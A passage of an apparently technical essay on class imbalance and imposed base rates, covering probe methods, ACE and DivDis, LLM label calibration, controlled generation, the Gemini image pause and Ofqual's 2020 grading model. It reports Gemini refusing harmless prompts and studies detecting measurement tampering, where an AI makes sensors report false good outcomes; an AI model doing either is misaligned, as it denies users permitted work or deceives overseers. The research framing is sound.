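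With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, only easy-to-hard generalisation exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. This method trains a probe on an easy task with known answers, in this case comparing the sizes of numbers, and applies it to the hard task. It never trains on the command sequences, so their imbalance can't affect it. Its AUROC was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, the larger of two language models, but only 0.67 with the 8B version. With the 8B model, CCS could reach 0.75 when its training set was balanced.

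In a batch of 99 safe sequences and one malicious one, an AUROC of 0.87 means that on average about 13 safe sequences look more suspicious than the malicious one. At 0.67, the average is about 33. Even the best result would leave reviewers with many false alarms.

Imbalance did less damage than expected on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on proposed solutions to school maths problems and varied the share of correct ones from 0% to 100%. When every solution was correct, CCS did much worse than with a balanced set, as the normalisation argument predicts. But when every solution was wrong, it did as well as with a balanced set or better, although normalising should have removed truth in that case too. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't test an explanation. One possibility is that the model represents some wrong solutions as more wrong than others. Subtracting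 an average removes only what the solutions have in common, so a probe could still learn from those differences.

The scores for CCS and similar methods are also somewhat inflated. These methods can separate two groups of statements but can't determine which group is true, and the researchers treated as true whichever group gave the higher AUROC. That choice requires labels, which a real user might not have.

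Canavan and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a weak classifier to produce rough labels and then resample the data to balance them. The moderation classifier from the first section flags 585 of 10,000 posts, 90 of them violations. A training set with 585 flagged and 585 unflagged posts would contain about 8% violations, much closer to balanced than the original 1% but still far from 50%. If the original data contained no violations, the resampled data wouldn't either. The resampled data would also vary mainly in whatever the weak classifier responds to, so a probe might learn the classifier's mistakes. The researchers warn that rebalancing could work poorly when other features are more prominent than truth.

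They also tried combining several probes, and training on both easy labelled data and hard unlabelled data, but this only partly solved the problems. Their main worry is that such failures would go unnoticed. Without labels for the hard task, a developer cannot directly tell that a method which did well on balanced benchmarks is failing.

### Logical rules instead of an assumed share

Some limits on class shares follow from logic and need no assumptions about the data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a whole dataset by searching for labels it can predict from one another. Giving every example the same label would make the labels easy to predict, so the search also penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct.

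If a dataset has four different answers to each problem, this rule limits the share of answers labelled correct to 25%, however good or bad the answers are. The share can be lower, since the rule allows all four to be labelled wrong. For comparisons, such as whether response A is better than response B, a developer can include each pair in both orders. If there are no ties, exactly half of the resulting statements are true.

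On mathematical solutions and common misconceptions, models trained on the method's labels did as well as models trained on correct labels. But the method did no better than chance when the researchers defined a "better" poem as one that mentioned the sun. The labels can be consistent and occur in the right proportions but still reflect a different idea of what makes a poem good.

### Several rules that fit the same training data

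Another group of methods is designed to learn several of the different rules that fit the training data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A model could classify all of these photographs correctly by recognising either the animal or the background, but the two rules would give different answers for a cow in the desert.

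The *mix rate* is the share of new cases on which two such rules disagree. Suppose 100 new photographs show 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass. The rules disagree on the 10 photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass, so the mix rate is 10%.

The mix rate differs from an output rate. In this example, each rule answers "cow" for 50 photographs. If there were 25 photographs of each combination, each rule would still answer "cow" 50 times, but the mix rate would be 50%. However, the output rates of two rules can't differ by more than the mix rate.

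DivDis, a method from Lee and colleagues, trains one network with two or more *heads*, separate outputs that share most of the network. All heads learn to predict the training labels. On new, unlabelled photographs, a penalty on mutual information pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict another's.

A head could avoid this penalty by predicting the same label for every example. DivDis therefore has an optional second penalty, like the one used in test-time adaptation, that pushes the proportion of each label in a head's predictions on the new data towards a chosen target. In six tests where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, the second penalty raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points in four and lowered it by less than a point in the other two.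 Some of the gains were no larger than the variation between runs.

DivDis wasn't very sensitive to the target. On Waterbirds, a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, a target of 10% still gave almost 80% accuracy for the worst group. This helps because one target can't be right for every head. In one version of the dataset, for example, about 21% of the new photographs show waterbirds but 50% show water.

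Independence also implies a particular mix rate. If the rules answer "cow" at rates *a* and *b*, independent answers disagree at a rate of

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*

This is 50% when both rates are 50%, and 18% when both are 10%. In the example with 10 odd photographs out of 100, the animal and background rules disagree far less often than independence requires, so DivDis would penalise the pair of rules it is meant to find.

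Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, make a stronger assumption. Their method, D-BAT, first trains one model in the ordinary way, which usually learns the simplest rule. It then trains a second model to match the training labels but disagree with the first on new data. For each new case, the penalty is

−log(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' scores. It is zero only if the models certainly disagree, so the total is zero only at a mix rate of 100%. If the first model has learned backgrounds, the penalty pushes the second to call a cow on grass a camel. A small weight on the penalty can limit the damage.

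### ACE and its lower bound

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, assume only that the mix rate is at least some chosen value. With two heads, their method works on each batch of new cases as follows:

1. For each case, calculate the probability that head 1 answers "cow" and head 2 "camel", which is *p*₁(1 − *p*₂), and the probability of the reverse, (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂.
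2. For each of these two kinds of disagreement, select the *k* most likely cases. If the lower bound is 10% and the batch has 100 cases, *k* is 5 for each kind.
3. Train both heads to disagree more confidently on the selected cases, and leave the other cases alone.

The loss on the new cases is

average of [−log *p*₁ − log(1 − *p*₂)] over the first *k* cases + average of [−log(1 − *p*₁) − log *p*₂] over the other *k*

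The table applies this to four photographs, with a lower bound of 50%, so that *k* = 1.

| Photograph | Head 1's score for "cow" | Head 2's score for "cow" | Probability of cow, camel | Probability of camel, cow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Camel on sand | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Cow on sand | 0.60 | 0.40 | **0.36** | 0.16 |
| Camel on grass | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.16 | **0.36** |

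The method selects the cow on sand and the camel on grass. It trains head 1 to output "cow" and "camel" respectively, and head 2 to output the reverse. Head 1 moves towards classifying photographs by animal, and head 2 towards classifying them by background. The method does not train the heads to disagree about the two ordinary photographs.

Daniels and colleagues prove when each loss allows the intended pair of rules to reach its minimum. For ACE, the lower bound for each kind of disagreement must not exceed its true rate. A bound of zero always meets this condition, but it reduces the method to ordinary training. DivDis requires the mix rate to equal the value implied by independence, and D-BAT requires it to be 100%. Meeting these conditions doesn't ensure success, because wrong rules may also reach the minimum.

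The researchers tested the methods on six datasets, with true mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above and poorly at lower rates. DivDis performed best at 50%, and D-BAT at 100%.

A separate test on Waterbirds shows the harm in using a bound that is true but much too low. About 5% of the training photographs showed birds on the "wrong" background, compared with about half of the new photographs. One head should learn to recognise birds, and the other should learn to recognise backgrounds.

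| Method | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on backgrounds | Accuracy on birds, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| ACE, at least 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, at least 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |

The low bound was still better than ordinary training on all three measures, while D-BAT's false assumption made it much worse at recognising birds.

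### Why a lower bound is safer, and when it fails

An exact rate is wrong if it is too high or too low, while a lower bound is wrong only if it is too high. The table shows the minimum number of mistakes each requirement forces on 100 new cases. A mistake is a case where the two rules have to disagree when they should agree, or agree when they should disagree.

| True mix rate | "Exactly 50%" | "At least 10%" |
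| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 45 | 5 |
| 10% | 40 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 0 |

The same idea could make the half-batch rule safer. If a developer were confident only that at least 2 of 100 pieces of code had a flaw, the student could give a hard label of 1 to its top 2 and follow the supervisor on the rest. In the batch with 5 flaws, both hard labels would be right. If the batch had no flaws, the rule would produce 2 wrong hard labels instead of 50. But it would correct fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

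A bound can force wrong labels even when the total mix rate satisfies it, because ACE by default divides the bound equally between the two kinds of disagreement. In one version of Waterbirds, one kind makes up 40% of the new photographs and the other only 10%. A total bound of 50% requires 25% of each, so at least 15% of the photographs get a wrong label. For uneven datasets like this, Daniels and colleagues used a variant that selects the most likely disagreements of either kind. It worked better on those datasets but worse on evenly divided data.

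Batches create a similar problem, because a bound that is true for the whole dataset is often false for a single batch. Suppose each kind of disagreement makes up 5% of the new cases, and the total bound is correctly set at 10%. In a batch of 64, the method selects 3 cases of each kind, but about 37% of random batches contain fewer than 3 cases of a given kind. A developer should therefore set the bound somewhat below the best estimate of the mix rate.

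That estimate is hard to get without labels. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with many different bounds and comparing the loss on held-out data. The loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rise. This worked very well on artificial images and moderately well on real ones, but the researchers used the true rates to decide how large a rise should count.

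ACE was also tested on *measurement tampering*, in which an AI system makes sensors report a good outcome that didn't happen. One rule would identify real good outcomes, and another would identify good readings. The rules can disagree only when the readings are good but the real outcome is bad. About 10% of the untrusted cases were fake, which matched the bound of 10%. On one of two datasets, ACE's AUROC was within a percentage point of the best method's. On the other, ACE scored below the best method but clearly above simpler ones.

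In practice, a developer wouldn't know how often a system tampers. If it tampered in 2% of cases, a bound of 10% would make the heads classify many honest measurements as fake. If it never tampered in the data the developer collected, every bound above zero would be false. The 100% safe training sets in the stress test likewise contained no unsafe examples, and assuming a rate can't supply the missing examples in either case.

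Daniels and colleagues also warn that even with a correct bound, the heads may learn to disagree about something irrelevant. In the example with cows and camels, they might disagree about 10 unusually dark photographs, which would satisfy the bound without separating animals from backgrounds. Labelling a few of the cases where the heads disagree could reveal this. If one head has learned the intended rule, it will be right on nearly all of them, but if the heads disagree about lighting, each will probably be right about half the time. When nobody can label those cases, the developer can check that the heads disagree as often as assumed, but not whether either has learned the intended rule.

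## Category balance in language-model labels and generated content

Many developers now label data with a language model, as Pinterest does when it measures prevalence. They prompt the model to classify a text as, say, positive or negative, and compare the probabilities it gives to the two answer words. Those probabilities depend partly on the answer words and the prompt, so the overall balance of labels can be wrong even if the data never change.

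*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with prompts that contained a few labelled examples. GPT-3 favoured answers that were common in the prompt, answers near its end, and words that were common in the model's training data. In one test, three of the four example reviews were positive but the last was negative, and GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Changing only the order of four examples could move its accuracy on film reviews from 54% to 93%.

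Much of this error came from where the cutoff between answers was set. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, but raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate.

### Contextual calibration

Finding the right threshold normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues estimated it by replacing the review with text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then assign each answer a probability of 50%. With one prompt, GPT-3 assigned 61.8% to "Positive" and 38.2% to "Negative".

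*Contextual calibration* divides the probability the model gives each answer by the probability it gives that answer for an empty input. Suppose the empty input scores 0.618 for "Positive" and 0.382 for "Negative", and a review scores 0.60 and 0.40. The results are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative". Dividing each by their sum gives 0.48 and 0.52, so the label changes to "Negative". With two answers, this is the same as raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

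This is Bayes reweighting with 61.8% as the old base rate and 50% as the new one. If only 20% of reviews were positive, and the empty input accurately measured the base rate built into the scores, the corrected score would be 0.19 instead of 0.48. But contextual calibration doesn't force half the labels to be positive, because the threshold stays at 0.618 regardless of the mix of reviews. If every review is glowing, they can all still be labelled positive.

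An input that looks empty to a person can still influence the model. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested contextual calibration, which uses such inputs to estimate a model's bias, on tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether a sentence answers a question. When both texts are "N/A", they match, which probably pushes the model towards answering yes. On that task, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of one version of Google's PaLM 2 from 81.2% to 56.9%.

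Label length can also bias a model's answers. Language models process text in fragments called tokens, and *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that existing calibration methods typically consider only single-token labels. The paper's own method covers the whole label, adjusting its probability for length and then dividing by the probability for the empty input.

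### Batch calibration

Zhou and colleagues used the model's average output on the real texts instead of its output on an empty input. Their method, *batch calibration*, takes each answer's log-probability for a text and subtracts that answer's average log-probability across the batch. With two answers, a text gets the label "positive" if its log-odds of being positive are above the batch average. About ten unlabelled texts are enough for it to work well.

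Batch calibration raised average accuracy over 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% for the smaller PaLM 2 model and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger one. But it lowered the larger model's accuracy by about three points on two tasks that involve judging whether sentences or questions have the same meaning.

Batch calibration makes a stronger assumption about balance than contextual calibration because its threshold depends on which texts are in the batch. Suppose a model with no bias toward "violating" or "harmless" labels 100 posts, 10 of which break the rules, and its average log-odds for "violating" are −1.6. Batch calibration then adds 1.6 to every post's log-odds.

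| Posts | Number | Log-odds of "violating" | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations | 10 | +2 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Harmless, with some suspicious words | 45 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Plainly harmless | 45 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Before the correction, a threshold of 0.5 flags exactly the 10 violations. After it, the same threshold flags 55 posts, 45 of them harmless.

But the same log-odds could arise if the model favours "harmless" and the 45 suspicious posts do break the rules. Batch calibration would then correct 45 errors. The scores are identical in the two cases, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

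Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that uses a small labelled sample to choose how much of the average, if any, to subtract. This raised accuracy by only one point on average, but by nine points on the task where it helped most.

### Tests on balanced and unbalanced data

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, showed how strongly models can prefer one answer word. They tested five models on the same kinds of classification task with 20 different pairs of answer words. When the answers were "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" for nearly every text, even though the examples in the prompt used both words equally often. When the answers were "strong" and "weak", all five classified the texts properly. Half the test texts belonged to each class, so always giving the same answer was right about 50% of the time, the same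 as guessing.

Guo and Yuan then applied both corrections to 45 cases of this kind. Contextual calibration repaired 16. Among the most severe cases, it never worked if the empty input accounted for less than 55% of the model's average lean on real texts. Batch calibration restored balanced output in all 45 cases but good accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the scores no longer contained useful information about the texts, so the labels were balanced but close to guesses. They regard batch calibration as a way to locate the bias rather than a fix for deployed systems, because it needs a batch of test texts.

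In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) tested the two methods on a model that classified short stretches of computer logs as normal or abnormal. Neither method consistently improved the balance of the model's answers. In this test too, half the examples were abnormal. Equal shares were therefore the right target in both studies, so neither can show how many false alarms the corrections would cause if abnormal logs or violating posts were rare.

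The method in *Transductive Zero-Shot Audio Classification with Audio-Language Models* (2026) labels a batch of sound clips together and implicitly assumes that every class is about equally common. It normally raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, but the gain fell to 3.1 points when the most common class was 20 times as frequent as the rarest. In this case, the wrong assumption reduced the benefit without eliminating it, and rare classes still gained more than common ones.

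*Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish a model's preference for certain classes from a real class imbalance in image classification. Both add one constant per class to the model's log-scores, so they can't be distinguished using only the scores from comparing images with class names. The method starts from predictions balanced by a KL projection, refines them using similarities among the images, and measures how much of the original imbalance returns. If more than half returns, the method treats the imbalance as real and restores the original predictions. Otherwise, it keeps the balanced ones.

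An operator who knows the base rate can enter it directly. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) does this, using the correction of Saerens and colleagues, in a system for cases where a supplied text contradicts what a language model learned in training. On two test sets, calibration error was lowest when the stated rate matched the true one (25% in the first and 11.4% in the second). On the second set, the error remained high even at the true rate because the label-shift assumption didn't hold.

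These corrections only shift the boundary between the classes, as do the rate constraints described earlier. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) criticises this limitation.

Correcting only the total also has limits. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that judged the work of AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of problem it should have found. Adjusted counting can make up for missed failures if a judge flags at least some cases, but this judge flagged nothing in one batch. No reweighting can recover a failure rate from zero flags, so only human labels could show how many failures there were.

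### Generating text with a chosen share

A developer can constrain a language model itself so that a chosen share of the texts it generates falls in a given category. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) used a version of GPT-2 that they had trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, and the researchers wanted to raise that share to half.

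They looked for the probability distribution over texts that meets the target and is otherwise as close as possible to the original model, as measured by KL divergence. The solution has the form

new probability of a text ∝ original probability × e^(λφ)

where φ is 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and λ is a number chosen to meet the target. Several targets can apply at once, in which case the exponent is a sum with one λ and one φ for each.

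Raising the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to 50% means raising the odds from 0.08 to 1, so e^λ is about 12.5. Each biography of a woman becomes about 12.5 times as likely relative to each biography of a man, but the relative probabilities among the women's biographies don't change. If most of the original model's women are actresses, most of the new model's women will be too.

With several features, Khalifa and colleagues find the λs by sampling many texts from the original model, weighting each by its exponential factor, and adjusting the λs until the weighted shares match the targets. The result gives the relative probability of any finished text, but not an efficient way to write one word after another. They therefore train a second model to imitate it:

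1. Start with two copies of the original model, one to write texts and one to train.
2. Have the first copy write a text. Compare the text's weight under the target formula with its probability under the first copy.
3. Raise the text's probability in the second copy in proportion to that ratio. At first, a woman's biography counts 12.5 times as much as a man's.
4. Check from time to time whether the trained copy is closer to the target distribution than the copy that writes the texts. If it is, use it to write the next ones.

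Step 4 matters most for rare features because the early samples contain few useful examples. The table shows the results of two experiments, one with a single target and one with four targets at once.

| Subject of the biography | Target | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 50% | 7% | about 36% |
| Art | 40% | 10–11% | 32% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20% |
| Business | 10% | 11% | 10% |
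| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 12% |

All the shares moved toward their targets, but the largest increases fell well short. The target formula meets the target shares, so most of the gap arose in training the model to imitate the formula. An increase from 7.4% to 36% multiplies the odds by about 7, not 12.5.

Keeping a trained model close to the original protects quality. Khalifa and colleagues also trained models to write only "very positive" texts, and compared their method with others that rewarded such texts. A model trained with one of those other methods produced the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism in all 10,000 samples, so it met the requirement every time but had become useless.

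The target also depends on whatever program recognises the feature, because its mistakes bias the measured share as any classifier's do.

A developer can also ask for a given share of women in the prompt, but a chatbot that writes one biography per conversation cannot keep count across conversations. For an even split, it would have to choose a woman at random half the time, and ten biographies would then include exactly five women only about a quarter of the time. A developer who needs an exact number can more simply specify the subject's sex in each prompt, or generate extra biographies and select from them. Collecting 500 women's biographies from the original model would take about 6,800 attempts.

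### A share overall and a share within each category

The smallest change that meets an overall target can have surprising effects within categories. Suppose 30% of a model's biographies are about artists, of whom 20% are women, and 70% are about athletes, of whom 2% are women, so 7.4% of all the biographies are about women. The table shows what happens when the formula above raises that share to 50%.

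| | Share of biographies, before | Share of biographies, after | Women, before | Women, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artists | 30% | 53% | 20% | 76% |
| Athletes | 70% | 47% | 2% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 7.4% | 50% |

Neither profession has equal numbers of men and women, and artists have become much more common although nobody requested this. A developer who wants half of each profession to be women has to set a separate target for each profession.

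Khalifa and colleagues tested one profession at a time, requiring all generated biographies to be about that profession and half to be about women. The share about women was 29% in the science test and between 32% and 38% in the sports, art and business tests. The share about the requested profession ranged from 75% to 93%.

### The Gemini images

The same problem arises with each prompt to an image generator. In early February 2024, Google enabled its chatbot Gemini to create pictures of people. It paused the feature about three weeks later, after critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Pictures that caused outrage included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo (2024), and Gemini also seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people.

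Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because it has users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests for a specific type of person or a particular historical setting. Gemini also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

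Raghavan mentions no numerical target, and Google may not have set one, but a fixed share would produce the same kind of mistake. Suppose a generator makes 100 images for each of four prompts, and half the images for each prompt show women.

| Prompt | Images that should show women | Images that do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A medieval nun | 100 | 50 |
| An 18th-century pope | 0 | 50 |
| A female pilot | 100 | 50 |
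| A male nurse | 0 | 50 |
| All four | 200 | 200 |

The overall share is exactly right, but half the images for every prompt are wrong, so a developer who monitored only the total would miss the errors.

The right share of women also depends on what users ask for. If requests for popes and male nurses triple, only 200 of the 800 images, or 25%, should show women. Forcing the share back to 50% would make at least 200 images wrong.

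Limiting the target to prompts that leave the characteristic open avoids these errors, but the system then has to recognise those prompts. Neither "a Viking" nor "a person walking a dog" mentions ethnicity, but "a Viking" implies a historical setting. The total can also leave out refusals, because a refused prompt produces no image to count. A generator could show a balanced range of people while refusing every request for one group.

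### Which share to aim for

When a prompt doesn't specify a characteristic, a developer can match its real-world distribution, aim for a chosen ideal, or set no target and accept whatever the model produces.

One advantage of matching the world is that people can check the result against data. Matching is the natural choice when the outputs represent a real population, for example when a company generates practice posts to estimate how many false alarms its moderators will face. But the developer still has to decide which population to match. Nurses may differ from country to country, and a product used worldwide has no obvious reference group. Training data are not a neutral record either, since a collection of biographies reflects whose lives people chose to write about.

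The argument for using an ideal rate is that generated content can influence what people consider normal. Khalifa and colleagues present their method as a possible remedy for social biases that language models pick up from the web and that can harm marginalised groups. Their 50% target for women is a policy choice, so data on existing biographies can't refute it. One objection is that somebody has to choose the ideal for millions of users who may disagree with it. Another is that the outputs can mislead, as would happen if an article about how few women work in a profession had an illustration in which half the people shown were women.

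Following the prompt alone lets users choose whom to depict, which is clearly right when they have made that choice. When the prompt is open, however, the model still has to depict someone, and without a target its training determines whom. The results may not match real-world proportions. If 70% of the people in a profession are men and the generator always draws the most typical example, every image will show a man.

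Raghavan's account combines two of these aims: accuracy for specific prompts and a range of people for open ones. That seems a sensible default for a general image generator, because an explicit request is better evidence of what the user wants than any average across users. But it doesn't settle how wide the range should be. For open prompts, developers of a tool that illustrates statistics have good reason to match real-world proportions, while developers of one that makes pictures for children's books may have good reason not to.

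## Imposing rates on schools and demographic groups

An operator can impose a rate on each school, region or demographic group instead of one rate for everyone. The rate then has to be right for each group, not only on average. A school's rate may be right in the long run but wrong this year, and if two groups have different true rates, a common rate must be wrong for at least one of them.

### A class of 20

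Suppose 10% of students fail a course in the long run, so an examiner requires exactly two failures in every class of 20. If each student independently has a 10% chance of failing, the true number of failures varies from class to class.

| Failures in the class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 12% | 27% | 29% | 19% | 9% | 4% |

Two is the most likely number of students who deserve to fail, but there is a 71% chance that the true number is different. In about one class in eight, every student deserves to pass, but the rule still fails two. Even an examiner who ranked the students perfectly would make about one wrong decision per class on average under this rule.

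These errors come from applying the 10% to each class. Among the 20,000 students in 1,000 such classes, the number who deserve to fail will usually be within 85 of 2,000. If an examiner ranked all 20,000 correctly and failed the bottom 2,000, about 34 decisions would be wrong on average. Failing the bottom two in every class would also fail 2,000 students nationally, but about 1,030 decisions would be wrong.

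### The A-level grades of 2020

A levels are exams that students in England usually take at 18, and universities use the results to select applicants. The grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. It told Ofqual, the exams regulator, that grades should follow a similar distribution to earlier years. Ofqual asked schools to submit the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students in each subject.

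Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why the regulator didn't use the teachers' grades unadjusted. Those grades would have raised the share at A or above from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%, compared with a change of about one point the previous year. Ofqual wanted universities and employers to be able to compare grades across years. It also wanted to protect students whose teachers graded strictly, because some schools had been more generous than others and there had been no time to agree a common standard.

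Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day. That may be a reasonable prediction for any one student, but every year some students have a bad day, so the predicted grades are too high overall. Ofqual trusted the teachers' rankings more, because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades.

The model worked as follows. The numbers come from Ofqual's own example of a school with 35 students in a subject.

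1. Take the school's results in the subject over the past three years. Of 89 earlier students, 38 got a B or better, which is 42.7%.
2. Use national data to estimate how likely students are to get each grade, given their results in GCSEs, the exams they took at 16. Of the students in the top tenth for GCSE results, 94.5% got a B or better in this subject, compared with 26.3% in the fifth tenth.
3. Apply these national chances to the school's earlier students and to its current ones. They predict a B or better for 38.3% of the earlier students and 43.7% of the current ones, so the current group looks stronger by 5.4 points.
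4. Add this difference to the school's past result, after reducing it to allow for students without GCSE records. Here 89% of students had them, so the prediction is 42.7% + 0.89 × 5.4, or 47.5%.
5. Give a B or better to the 17 students at the top of the teachers' ranking, since 17 out of 35 is as close as possible to 47.5%. Fill the other grades in the same way.
6. Move the grade boundaries slightly across the whole country so that each subject meets a national prediction. The students closest to a boundary change grade first.

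These steps did not use the grades that teachers had proposed. The model imposed one distribution on each school and another on the country, and the teachers decided only which student got which place.

Like the class of 20, a school can differ from its long-run rate by chance. If each of the 35 students had a 47.5% chance of a B or better, exactly 17 would get one in only about 13% of years. Rounding made this worse for rare grades. Suppose the model predicts that 3% of a class of 20 will fail, or 0.6 of a student. Step 5 rounds this up to one and fails the student at the bottom of the ranking, although there is a 54% chance that nobody in such a class deserves to fail. If the model predicts an A* for 2% of the class, or 0.4 of a student, step 5 rounds this down to zero, however good the top student is. Only the small national adjustment in step 6 could change either result.

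### The exception for small groups

Ofqual recognised that past results are a poor guide for very small groups. It measured the size of a group by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry over the past years:

size = 2 / (1 / current students + 1 / past students)

The weight on teachers' grades depended on a measure of size that combined the current class with past results. If a school enters the same number of students every year, three years of past results make this measure 1.5 times the class size. When the measure was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. Above 15, the model ignored those grades, and in between it used a weighted mixture. So a class of three (a measure of 4.5) kept its teachers' grades, a class of eight (12) got a distribution with 30% of the weight on them, and a class of 20 (30) got one that ignored them.

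In an annex, the consultant Mike Cresswell defends the lower limit with a significance test. With five students or fewer, the test can't show a significant difference between the teachers' grades and the model's, even if the teachers gave everyone the top grade and the model failed them all. This is a good reason not to overrule the teachers of five students, but it doesn't show that the model was reliable for a class of ten.

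The exception also favoured small classes, because teachers' grades were generous on average. The share of grades at A or above rose by 13.3 points in German, where 70% of schools had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and by 0.5 points in psychology, where 8% did. The share rose by 4.7 points at independent schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, and small classes probably explain part of that difference. Ofqual could have offset the generosity by lowering grades in larger classes, but decided this would be unfair to the students in those classes.

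### Accuracy, withdrawal and criticism

Ofqual tested the model by predicting the 2019 grades from earlier results. Teachers hadn't ranked their students in 2019, so the test ranked students by their actual exam marks. The share of grades that the model predicted exactly ranged from 27% in Italian to 68% in history, and was 61% in mathematics. The ranking was correct apart from ties, and Ofqual also matched the national totals, so nearly all the errors came from giving schools the wrong distribution of grades. Teachers' rankings contain mistakes, so the model was probably less accurate for larger classes in 2020.

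Ofqual emphasised that most errors were small. When it left out schools with fewer than ten entrants, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 subjects. It also compared the model with ordinary marking, in which an examiner's marks quite often lead to a different grade from a senior examiner's. But an examiner has read the student's work, and a difference of one grade can lose a student a university place.

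A modified version of the model gave a school's history less weight when few students had taken the subject. It was slightly more accurate than the original in all four A levels in the main comparison, for example 58.4% against 56.7% in religious studies. Ofqual still chose the original, partly because its errors depended less on the social and ethnic make-up of schools.

In the results Ofqual published on 13 August, the model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades (about 281,000), left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. The share of grades at A or above was 27.6%, so Ofqual had largely achieved its national aim. Many of the lowered grades had probably been too high, but without an exam neither the students nor Ofqual could show which ones.

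After widespread criticism, Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades within days. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), each student instead received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. Because no one got less than the teacher's grade, at least 37.7% of grades were at A or above, and at most 39.9% were, because the model had raised only 2.2% of grades. That was at least one and a half times the 2019 share. The change helped students whom the model had wrongly marked down, but it also kept the advantage of those with generous teachers.

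*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) accepts adjusting teachers' grades based on how they have compared with past exam results at the same school, as long as the staff and their habits are fairly stable. Such an adjustment would lower grades at a school where teachers usually overestimate by one grade, but would still let an unusually strong class do better than earlier ones. The paper objects to making individual grades follow the school's past results in such detail, because a grade is supposed to reflect a student's own achievement.

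### Equal rates for demographic groups

*Demographic parity* requires a system to give a certain output at the same rate in every group, for example to approve the same share of men's and women's loan applications. If the true base rates differ, this forces errors. Suppose 50% of the applicants in group A would repay a loan and 30% of those in group B would, and the lender approves a share *s* of each. By the error floor described earlier, the error rate within a group is at least the distance between its output rate and its base rate. Therefore

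error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |*s* − 0.50| + |*s* − 0.30| ≥ 0.20

The last step holds because any number's distances from 0.50 and 0.30 add up to at least 0.20. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves in general that the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference in their base rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) adds that at least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half that difference. The table shows the lowest possible error rates, which a lender can reach only by ranking the applicants in each group perfectly.

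| Share approved in both groups | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
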